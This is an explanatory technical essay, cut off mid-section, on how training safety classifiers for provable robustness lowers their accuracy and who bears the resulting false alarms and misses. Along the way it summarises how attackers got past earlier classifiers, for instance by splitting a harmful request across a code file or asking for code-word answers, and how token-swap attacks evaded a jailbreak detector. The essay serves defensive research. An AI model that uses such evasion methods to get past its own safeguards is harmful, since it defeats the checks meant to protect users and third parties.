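# The accuracy cost of training safety classifiers to be certifiable, and who bears it

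## Safety classifiers, certificates and the errors that count

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless so that an operator can block it, send it to a reviewer or let it pass. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on requests and replies, and social media platforms run them on posts. Someone who wants a harmful answer can sometimes flip the label by altering a request slightly, for instance by adding a string of odd words to the end. One response is certified training, which aims to produce a classifier for which one can prove, input by input, that no alteration up to a stated size changes the label. A classifier trained this way tends to make more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered inputs than one trained only for accuracy.

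Anyone deciding whether to deploy a certifiable safety classifier needs to know how much accuracy the training loses and on which inputs. A loss of two percentage points could be spread evenly across all users, or it could fall entirely on requests in Yoruba or on one rare kind of harm. Researchers have measured this loss mostly on image classifiers. Few studies attach certificates to safety classifiers, so we infer a good deal of what we can say about them from related fields.

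### What the classifier does and where it sits

A written policy defines what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of openly available safety classifiers whose policy has nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. The policy also has a middle label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. The classifier counts these texts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. On one public benchmark, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode (out of 100, on a measure that rewards catching harm and penalizes false alarms). On another, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The benchmarks follow different policies, and whether a label is correct depends on the policy.

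A classifier can judge the request before it reaches the language model or judge the reply afterwards, and each position has a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers by scattering a harmful request across the functions of a harmless-looking code file, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. Anthropic's newer design judges the reply together with the request. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. That is about half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the newer design.

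Systems also differ in how they handle flagged content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's classifiers check everything the model takes in, including text the user didn't type, such as files and search results, and most flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused. A platform may remove flagged content, make it less visible or send it to a human reviewer.

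### The threshold

Most safety classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the classifier flags a text as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment, in front of a small language model. Without Jev, the language model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless ones. When Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. A gentler version blocked prompts immediately only at 0.9 and checked the reply in doubtful cases. It answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused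 4.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from a benchmark of innocent questions with alarming wording ("How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?"), so ordinary users would see a refusal rate far below 10.8%.

Operators often fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds for the first version of its system, by searching for those that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under set caps. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

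Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while switching to a different classifier may reduce one without increasing the other. On high-risk medical questions, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, with false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3% respectively. OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms but blocked only 46% of harmful queries. When certified training reduces accuracy, it makes the classifier itself worse, so it catches fewer harmful queries at a given false-alarm rate or refuses more harmless people at a given recall.

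### A certificate on ten prompts

A perturbation set is the set of altered versions of an input that a guarantee covers. In the invented example below, it contains every text that can be made from the original with at most two edits, each adding, deleting or replacing one word. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every version in an input's perturbation set. An input's certified radius is the size of the largest alteration for which the proof holds.

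| | Prompt | Right label | Verdict | Certified radius (word edits) | Certificate at two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a letter threatening my neighbour | harmful | flagged | 3 | yes |
| 2 | How do I get into my ex's email? | harmful | flagged | 2 | yes |
| 3 | Forge a sick note from my doctor | harmful | flagged | 1 | no |
| 4 | Set up a fake charity page to collect donations | harmful | flagged | 0 | no |
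| 5 | What could I add to her drink that she wouldn't taste? | harmful | **passed** | 2 | **yes** |
| 6 | How do I get rid of a wasp nest? | harmless | passed | 2 | yes |
| 7 | Plan a birthday dinner for ten | harmless | passed | 4 | yes |
| 8 | Translate this soup recipe into French | harmless | passed | 3 | yes |
| 9 | What does carbon monoxide poisoning feel like? | harmless | passed | 1 | no |
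| 10 | How do I kill a stuck Python process? | harmless | **flagged** | 0 | no |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Here it is 80%, since the classifier mislabels only prompts 5 and 10. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that have both a correct label and a certificate at a stated radius. At a radius of two edits, six prompts have certificates and five of them are labelled correctly, so certified accuracy is 50%. It is 70% at one edit and 30% at three.

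In Prompt 5, the classifier passes a request that sounds like a plan to drug someone, and the certificate proves that it will still pass the request after any rewording of up to two words. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so where the model is confidently wrong, it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Proving that a prediction is correct would require having the right answer at the moment of use, which no current method has.

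Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. Every input then has a certificate, but the certificates are worthless. On the data used for the table, a classifier that passes everything has a recall of zero, yet its certified accuracy is 50% at any radius, the same as that of the table's classifier at two edits. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, passing everything would give a certified accuracy close to 100%.

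Small edits can change what a text means, a problem that images mostly lack. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a faint change in the brightness of some pixels, but two word edits turn prompt 6 into "How do I get rid of a body?", and the certificate proves that the classifier passes this too. A larger certified radius on a harmless prompt is therefore not always better. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a workable and meaningful notion of "nearby text" as an open problem. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), one of the few works with certificates for an actual safety classifier, narrows the problem by considering only additions to a prompt. These can be a suffix, a block inserted anywhere, or single tokens (words or pieces of words) scattered through the text. It also certifies only harmful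 prompts, on the reasoning that hardly anyone wants to make a harmless request look harmful.

The margin, the gap between the scores of the winning label and the runner-up, explains why some prompts get a small radius or none. When the margin is narrow, a small alteration may be enough to close it, and stability is harder to prove.

### Known attacks, adversarial training and certified training

People usually check a safety classifier by attacking it. Kezins and colleagues object that this shows only that the attacks people tried have failed. Anthropic's experience supports their objection. Paid testers sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none found a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards) that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside that programme did find such jailbreaks,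 using automated tools and substantial effort.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for the alteration to each training input that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered version. The search is approximate and can miss the worst case, so the classifier may be hard to fool, but there is no proof that it will resist attacks. Brau and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which researchers propose such a defence and show that it works against known attacks, and then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

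Certified training makes certificates hold for more inputs, or at larger radii. The certificate comes from a calculation that covers the whole perturbation set, either by limiting how fast the classifier's scores can change or by taking a vote over many altered copies of the input. It therefore holds even against attacks not yet invented, provided they stay inside the set. A full paraphrase or a translation lies well outside a set limited to two word edits. Cullen and colleagues worry that operators who hear "guaranteed" will drop their other defences. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. The first worry is more about how people sell and understand certificates than about the mathematics, but an operator who takes a certificate for a general promise of safety is mistaken.

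Classifiers that score well on tests can also have provable gaps. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on toxic text, drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 harmful examples, and calculated whether each classifier would flag every point inside. In every configuration, the classifier failed to flag at least one point. Their method cannot turn those points back into sentences, and a box around scattered points includes a lot of empty space, so nobody knows whether any real text corresponds to the unflagged points.

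### Who bears each error

A false alarm first affects the person wrongly refused. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the simple gate blocked the question "What is suicide?". Anthropic advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research at present, because the classifiers flag a large fraction of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The European Commission reports that EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. That comes to about 50 million reversals, but the 30% is not an error rate because it covers only decisions that users contested.

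When a classifier misses harmful text, the victim often took no part in the conversation, although in cases of self-harm the victim may be the writer. A neighbour who receives a threatening letter has no way of knowing that a classifier passed the request for it, and has nothing to appeal. Operators therefore learn much more about false alarms than about misses from complaints and appeals.

False alarms add to the work of the people who review flagged requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Out of a million requests, the classifier flags 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve items in the reviewers' queue are harmless. If certified training raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, the queue would nearly double in size but contain no more harmful requests.

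The operator pays for computing and review, and it risks losing customers if the classifier raises false alarms and damaging its reputation if the classifier misses harmful content. It also sets the threshold, so it has some control over how much of the burden falls on others. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, write that Anthropic tuned the model's safeguards "first for robustness" and that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic adapted the classifiers to new threats. Billing for blocked requests has also changed. In June 2026 Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. It now charges for such requests in three categories, including biology, that it says have its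 lowest false-positive rates.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose one category makes up 1% of harmful traffic, and a new classifier's recall on it falls from 90% to 50% while recall on everything else stays at 90%. Overall recall becomes

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 50% = 89.6%,

a fall of 0.4 points. Among 100,000 harmful requests, 1,000 belong to the category, and the classifier used to miss 100 of them. Now it misses 500. Clean accuracy moves even less, because harmless traffic dilutes it: if harmful requests are 1% of all requests, it falls by 0.004 points.

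The same arithmetic applies to any small group of inputs, including requests in low-resource languages, which have little text, and especially little labelled safety data, available for training. Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data, and all languages outside the thirteen most common share 5.6%.

In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results, the system answered 2.4% of harmful prompts across two benchmarks. It answered 0.4% of the 520 prompts in the blunter benchmark and 7.5% of the 200 in the other, which are harder to tell from harmless ones. Jev's average score was 0.98 on the first set and 0.87 on the second. As far as the study indicates, Jev's developers did not train it for certificates, so the gap reflects ordinary difficulty. But certificates depend on wide margins, and prompts closer to the threshold have less margin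 to lose. Certified training would plausibly reduce accuracy most on such prompts, but this is an inference from how certificates work, and the study did not measure it.

Public reporting does little to expose losses of this kind. According to the European Commission, EU rules require platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate, and that platforms should publish both recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). Recall for all harms together could still hide such a loss. In the example, it rounds to 90% both before and after the fall.

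## Training a classifier under a Lipschitz or stability bound

Lipschitz bounds, interval bounds and stability bounds all use a network's weights to calculate a limit on how far its scores can move when someone alters the input by a stated amount. An input is certified if its margin is too wide for any movement within that limit to close. These certificates hold with certainty, whereas those from adding random noise hold only with high probability. All three bounds can reduce accuracy because limiting the classifier's response to small alterations also limits its response to small differences that matter.

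### Margin divided by sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the whole network. If the first layer can at most double a change and the second can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Common activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), have a constant of 1.

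With a constant L for the whole network, the certificate takes one division:

certified radius = margin / (L × √2)

The √2 appears because a change to the input can lower the top label's score and raise the second label's at the same time. Suppose L is 6 and a prompt scores 2.1 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "harmless". The margin is 1.7, so the certified radius is 1.7 / (6 × √2) ≈ 0.20. Any change that moves the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model) by less than 0.20 leaves the label unchanged.

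Dividing all the scores by six would reduce L to 1, but it would also shrink the margin to 0.283, leaving the radius at 0.20. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, a common way of correcting a finished classifier's confidence by dividing its scores by a constant. It changes the stated probabilities but not the certificates, so larger radii have to come from training.

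A large margin is evidence of stability only when the classifier's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier whose margin on one picture was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A classifier with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Multiplying the layers' constants usually overestimates L, so the certificates are smaller than necessary but still valid. An underestimate is worse because it can make them invalid. Brau and colleagues warn that a standard method for computing the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that a formal check of one published certifier found errors that an attacker could exploit. The theorem assumes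 exact real numbers, but the deployed certifier uses rounded arithmetic.

### Where the accuracy goes

Developers usually hold every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 and then train for wide margins. A hinge loss can widen margins by penalizing each training example by the amount its margin falls short of L × √2 × the desired radius, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

An invented example shows how this produces mistakes. A developer wants certificates at a radius of 0.2 with L = 1, so each example needs a margin of 0.283. Nine harmless training prompts sit at almost the same point in embedding space, and one harmful prompt sits 0.15 away. Over that distance, the lead of "harmful" over "harmless" can change by at most √2 × 0.15 = 0.212. If the network places its boundary halfway, it labels all ten prompts correctly with a margin of 0.106 each, but the total penalty is 1.77.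 Giving the nine harmless prompts their full margin and mislabelling the harmful one reduces the penalty to 0.35, so training favours that option.

An unconstrained network could label all ten correctly, however close they were. If the harmful prompt had been 0.3 away instead of 0.15, the bounded network would also have labelled all ten correctly, although the harmful prompt's certified radius would have been only 0.1. In this setting, clean accuracy falls when prompts with opposite labels are closer together than the developer's requested radius, and the label with more prompts keeps its accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe such losses as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

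Many developers use a smoother loss with two settings, an offset and a temperature. The offset is a fixed amount, typically L × √2 × the desired radius, that training subtracts from the right label's score, so an example counts as learned only when the right label wins by more than that amount. The temperature divides the scores before the loss turns them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so training keeps widening margins on examples that the network already labels correctly. Brau and colleagues report that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but causes a larger drop in clean accuracy.

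Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing a network's scores by a temperature has the same effect as dividing its Lipschitz constant by that temperature. They add that a tightly bounded network can't match abrupt changes in the true probability of a label, so it smooths them over and ends up underconfident. They tested this on images. If it also holds for safety classifiers, scores would bunch together in the middle of the range, where an operator's choice of threshold matters most.

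### Counting character edits

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure changes to a text by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, which is more useful for typos than distance in embedding space. Their classifier is a small convolutional network that looks up a vector for each character, slides a window of five or ten characters along the text, sums the results over all positions and converts the sum into scores.

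Each of these steps has its own limit per edit. For the lookup, the limit is the larger of two numbers: the length of the longest character vector (for an insertion or deletion) and the greatest distance between two vectors (for a replacement). One character passes through every position of the window, so the window's limit is the sum of its weights' strengths at each position. The product of these two limits and the last layer's limit is the most that one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by this product, rounded down to a whole number of edits. Training divides each layer by its own limit, so that one edit changes the margin by at most 1. A text then needs a margin of at least 1 to be certified against one edit, and at least 2 for two edits.

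On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the constraint lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6% under one way of measuring vector length. Always giving the more common label would score 55.7%, so the constraint removed about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over that baseline. The constrained classifier's certified accuracy was 7.2%.

Another experiment penalized a high Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it at 1. A mild penalty kept clean accuracy at 81.6% but produced almost no certificates. Under a strong penalty, the network gave nearly every text the same label, which raised certified accuracy to 34.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.5%.

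The main tests covered four tasks, none of them about safety. For each task, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, one edit | Certified accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
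| Fake news (50 texts only) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

Part of the shortfall comes from the looseness of the bound. In an exhaustive check on the news topics, 62.1% of texts kept their correct label under every possible single edit, but the certificate covered only 38.8%. More than a third of the classifier's actual stability therefore goes unproved, even though the classifier takes the full loss in clean accuracy from the constraint. But the certificate takes only about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

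Short texts were harder to certify. On SST-2, sentences with a certificate averaged 127 characters and those without averaged 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character alters less of a long text's meaning. Another possible reason is that the network adds up evidence over all positions, which gives long texts wider margins. A safety classifier of this design would probably certify one-line requests less often than long ones.

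### Transformers

Most current safety classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, are transformers, and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant because of attention, the step that passes information between tokens. In this step, the model multiplies token vectors together to compute how much weight each token gets, then uses those weights to average vectors computed from the same tokens, so the input affects both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

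In a one-dimensional example, a token with the value 0 attends equally to two others, at +c and −c, so the output is 0. If the first token moves slightly, the weights shift towards one side by an amount proportional to c. The values they apply to are also of size c, so the output moves by roughly c² times the original change. Attention therefore magnifies the change about 100 times at c = 10 and 10,000 times at c = 100, and no single Lipschitz bound holds for every c.

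Token vectors in a real model have a limited size, so a finite bound is possible if the developer keeps values small throughout the network. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* for a 145-million-parameter transformer that predicts the next token of internet text. They capped the size of the token vectors, limited every weight matrix after each training step, rescaled attention and removed the usual normalization layers.

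With an overall bound of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for a well-tuned ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required relaxing the limits on the weights until the overall bound reached 10²⁶⁴, and training on four times as much text. Under a bound that large, even a wide margin certifies a radius that is effectively zero.

The true sensitivity of that model is probably far lower than the proven bound. Its largest internal value on a large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose. It multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, which may never occur together, but a certificate can rely only on a bound that has been proved.

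The accuracy loss was not always so large. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2, reached a lower error than a public baseline, though according to the paper that baseline may not have been tuned carefully. Predicting the next token also means choosing among tens of thousands of options, while a safety classifier has two or three. The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% therefore shows how hard it is to bound a deep transformer, not how much accuracy a safety classifier would lose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. An operator who wants a deterministic certificate today may have to start from a weaker kind of model, and would lose accuracy before certified training began.

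### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value inside the network. It starts with a range for each input number and works forward layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and constant terms b, write W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the negative ones:

new lower limit = W⁺ × lower + W⁻ × upper + b

new upper limit = W⁺ × upper + W⁻ × lower + b

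A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, so the upper and lower limits swap places. ReLU applies to both limits. If the lower limit on the winning label's lead over the other labels is positive, the input has a certificate.

The limits are always valid but often too wide, because IBP treats values that move together as if they moved independently. For example, if an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two internal values, p and q, both equal x + 2, then p and q each lie between 1 and 3. A lead of 1 + p − q is always 1, because p and q cancel. But IBP pairs the lowest p with the highest q, and vice versa, so it computes a range from −1 to 3. Because that range includes negative leads, IBP can't certify the label, even though the label can't change.

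Training narrows these ranges. The usual objective mixes two losses:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

The ordinary loss uses the lead on the unaltered input, and the verified loss uses the lower limit of the lead. The total weights the ordinary loss by κ and the verified loss by 1 − κ. If the lead is 1.0 and its lower limit is −0.5, the usual logarithmic losses are 0.31 and 0.97, and the total is 0.64 when κ is 0.5. When κ is 1, this is ordinary training. Lowering κ puts more weight on narrowing the ranges and less on labelling the examples correctly. Some of that narrowing is wasted because each range includes outcomes that no real alteration could produce. Developers commonly start with κ near 1 and lower it during training.

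IBP is also difficult to apply to text because it needs an input of fixed length, and inserting or deleting a character changes the length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that allowing any character to be replaced at any position is a problem too, because the starting ranges then cover every possible text of that length, and the network would have to give all of them the same label. Researchers have therefore mostly applied IBP only to replacements of words with listed synonyms.

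Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a workaround for single edits that runs each altered text through the first part of the network before forming ranges. It certified 61.5% of the full film reviews, about twice as many as their Lipschitz bound did for the same classifier, but took over two minutes per text. Training this way is impractical because a text can have tens of thousands of single-edit variants.

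### Synonym swaps and growth bounds

Growth bounds, a more detailed relative of the Lipschitz constant, are also used for synonym replacement. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a table that gives, for each pair of an input number and an output number, an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input. For a given output, multiplying each entry by the change in its input and adding up the results gives an upper limit on the output's total change. The training loss is (1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × the sum of the table's entries, so β balances accuracy against sensitivity much as κ does in IBP.

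*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds limits on how fast those rates change. The table below gives clean accuracy from the two studies on film reviews (IMDB) and on sorting questions into ten topics (Yahoo). A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

| Training method | Convolutional, IMDB | BiLSTM, IMDB | Convolutional, Yahoo | BiLSTM, Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
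| Ordinary | 89.7% | 89.1% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 77.6% | 63.1% | 54.3% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Growth bounds with second-order limits | 79.4% | 88.4% | 63.3% | 66.4% |

IBP lowered accuracy by 8 to 20 points. The first growth-bound method lowered it by almost nothing and slightly raised it in three of the four cases. That would be remarkable if the method also produced certificates at a useful radius, but neither study reports certified accuracy in the usual sense. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is the share of reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly under one particular attack. Their figures show that lowering sensitivity helps against known attacks, but not how many inputs are provably robust.

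The second-order method's main result needs more caution. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy under attack for the convolutional network on Yahoo, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. But the 90.7% covers only questions that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of the total, so the classifier would label about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The 67.3% also appears in the 2025 study, which drew its test questions at random, so that figure appears to include initial mistakes as failures. If so, the second-order method is about ten points behind the earlier one.

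The second-order formula doesn't tighten the guarantee for a given network, because it adds a positive amount to a first-order limit that already holds for every input. Any benefit must come from how the extra penalty changes training.

For recurrent networks, Bouri and colleagues calculate the bound only for the last step in each reading direction, so it leaves out how the effect of changing an early word builds up as the network processes the rest of the text.

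### Stability in a classifier that reads word by word

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) is one of the few certification studies about safety classifiers, and it addresses this build-up. Its classifiers, called "safety heads", are small models that work from a language model's token embeddings. They are state-space models, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the state.

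The simplest version follows two equations:

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ

sₜ = C·xₜ + D·uₜ

Here uₜ is the embedding of word t, xₜ is the state after reading it, and sₜ is the score. A, B, C and D are learned matrices. The model flags the text if the score after the last word is above zero.

The perturbation set contains every version of the text in which each number in each embedding moves by at most δ. At each step, the uncertainty about the state grows or shrinks by a factor of at most ‖A‖, and the new word adds at most δ‖B‖. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest row sum of A, ignoring minus signs, and ‖B‖ works the same way. If ‖A‖ is below 1, which is Thapliyal's contraction condition, the contributions form a shrinking series, and the uncertainty on either side never exceeds

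δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

With δ = 0.001, ‖B‖ = 1 and ‖A‖ = 0.9, the limit is 0.01 regardless of the text's length. C and D turn this limit into a range for the score, and a correctly labelled text is certified if the whole range is on the correct side of zero.

Thapliyal enforces the condition with a hinge penalty, which adds λ × (‖A‖ − 1) to the training loss when ‖A‖ is above 1 and nothing when it is below. The trained models ended up with norms just under that threshold, at 0.998 or 0.999.

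#### The condition is sufficient but not necessary

Thapliyal also claims the reverse: once ‖A‖ reaches 1, the ranges must grow without limit as the text gets longer. A small counterexample shows that this is wrong. Take

A = [[0.5, 0.9], [0, 0.5]]

The row sums are 1.4 and 0.5, so ‖A‖ = 1.4. Let each new word add an uncertainty of 1 to both entries of the state. The second entry's uncertainty halves at each step and then gains 1, so it settles at 2. The first entry's uncertainty halves, then gains 0.9 × 2 from the second entry and 1 from the new word, so it settles at 5.6. Both stay bounded for texts of any length.

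The proof establishes only that an upper limit on the uncertainty grows without bound when ‖A‖ is 1 or more. It doesn't follow that the uncertainty itself does. These ranges stay bounded if repeated multiplication by A, with minus signs removed, eventually shrinks every vector toward zero, which can happen even when a row sum is above 1. A developer who enforces the row-sum condition therefore excludes some stable classifiers, and perhaps some accurate ones, with no gain in certifiability.

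The study also describes the ranges as exact, which is true only in special cases. Calculating a new range for each entry at every step discards information about how the entries move together, as in the IBP example. For A = [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], the calculated ranges widen at every step, although any disturbance actually dies away.

#### What contraction costs

The shrinking that limits the effect of an alteration also limits the effect of the original words. If ‖A‖ is 0.9, a word 50 steps before the end keeps at most 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of its weight in the final state. A harmful request followed by fifty words of small talk would barely affect the model's score. A norm closer to 1 preserves more of the text but weakens the guarantee.

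| ‖A‖ | Most that a word keeps after 50 steps | Limit on total uncertainty, as a multiple of what one word adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 1,000 |

Thapliyal's models are at the bottom of this table. They had to forget very little, which may be why the penalty did not visibly reduce accuracy. The test texts were also short, at no more than 64 words. Over that length, a norm of 0.999 limits the total to about 62 times what one word adds. The same formula gives nearly 2,900 times for the unpenalized model, which had a norm of 1.091.

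#### Results on toxic comments

Thapliyal trained the simple linear model on 10,000 online comments and tested certificates on 600 others. The table gives the share of correctly labelled comments that had a certificate.

| δ | With penalty, all | With penalty, toxic | Without penalty, all | Without penalty, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 41.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
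| 0.002 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

The study's main result is the rise from 41% to 59%, although one passage gives the second figure as 68%. At larger δ, there are some certificates with the penalty but practically none without it, and toxic comments receive fewer certificates than harmless ones.

The study reports no figure for clean accuracy, only that it stayed flat or rose slightly as the penalty grew. However, the published percentages all fit whole numbers of comments if the penalized model labelled 331 of the 600 comments correctly (34 toxic and 297 harmless) and the unpenalized model 300 (33 and 267). Clean accuracy would then be about 55% with the penalty and 50% without it, and certified accuracy, which counts mislabelled comments as failures, would be 33% and 20.5%. The rise among toxic comments, from 24% to 59%, would be from 8 comments to 20.

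If the reconstruction is right, these models labelled comments little better than chance, so we can't tell from them whether contraction harms a good classifier. Thapliyal presents the model as a test of the theory, not as a competitive detector.

The certificates also cover only very small changes. At δ = 0.0001, where the 59% applies, the permitted change is smaller than the average effect of dropping one character from a word. Some synonym swaps come within range only at around δ = 0.001, where the penalized model certifies 12% of the toxic comments it gets right. Thapliyal calls this comparison a rough guide, since the certificate allows every word to shift slightly while a real edit changes one word a lot. The average score of a correctly flagged toxic comment was 0.14, about the same as the uncertainty at δ = 0.001. Wider margins would therefore improve certification more than stronger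 contraction would, as the Lipschitz formula also implies.

#### The jailbreak detector

The second half of the study covers a more capable head that detects jailbreak attempts. It has two state-space layers, a normalization step and an average over all the words, so it doesn't depend only on the final state. Thapliyal says the formal results apply only to the simple linear model, which means the proof doesn't cover this head, but still names certifiability as the detector's contribution in the conclusion.

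Its training set was tiny. The study gives a total of 770 examples, but the listed parts add up to 572, including 172 harmless prompts. The harmful examples come from the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection. The main test also uses 100 requests from JailbreakBench, so the training and test data seem to overlap. The harmless test set has 80 prompts.

The detector flagged 517 of 520 harmful requests in one other collection and 395 of 400 in another. At its default threshold, it also flagged 55.7% of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. An attacker who could see only the detector's score got 28 of 30 plainly worded harmful requests past it within ten steps by swapping individual tokens. An attacker with access to its weights got all 30 through. The same attacks failed on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates.

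For comparison, Thapliyal trained a logistic regression, which multiplies the average of a prompt's token embeddings by a list of weights and adds up the result. It did at least as well on every detection measure. It flagged all 520 requests in the first collection and 398 of 400 in the second, and on all three benchmarks it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

A linear classifier such as logistic regression is trivially certifiable, as Brau and colleagues note, so Thapliyal is wrong to defend the state-space design on the grounds that nobody can certify one. If each number in each embedding moves by at most δ, each number in the average embedding also moves by at most δ, and the score moves by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The certified radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by that sum. It doesn't shrink as the text gets longer,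 and because the calculation needs no special training, it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The radius depends on the weights, which the study does not list, so it may still be too small to cover even a one-word change.

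## Certifying by adding noise or erasing words

Randomized smoothing and erase-and-check don't require access to a classifier's weights. They run the classifier on many altered copies of an input and combine the results, so they also work on transformers, where Lipschitz bounds mostly fail. Smoothing uses the majority label, which can be wrong for safe or harmful inputs that the classifier originally labeled correctly. Erase-and-check flags a prompt if the classifier flags any copy, so it adds false alarms but no misses.

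### The vote and its radius

Smoothing came to text from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add a random amount to every number in the input, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They repeat this many times, run an ordinary "base" classifier on each noisy copy, and return the most common label. With two labels, the certificate is

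certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

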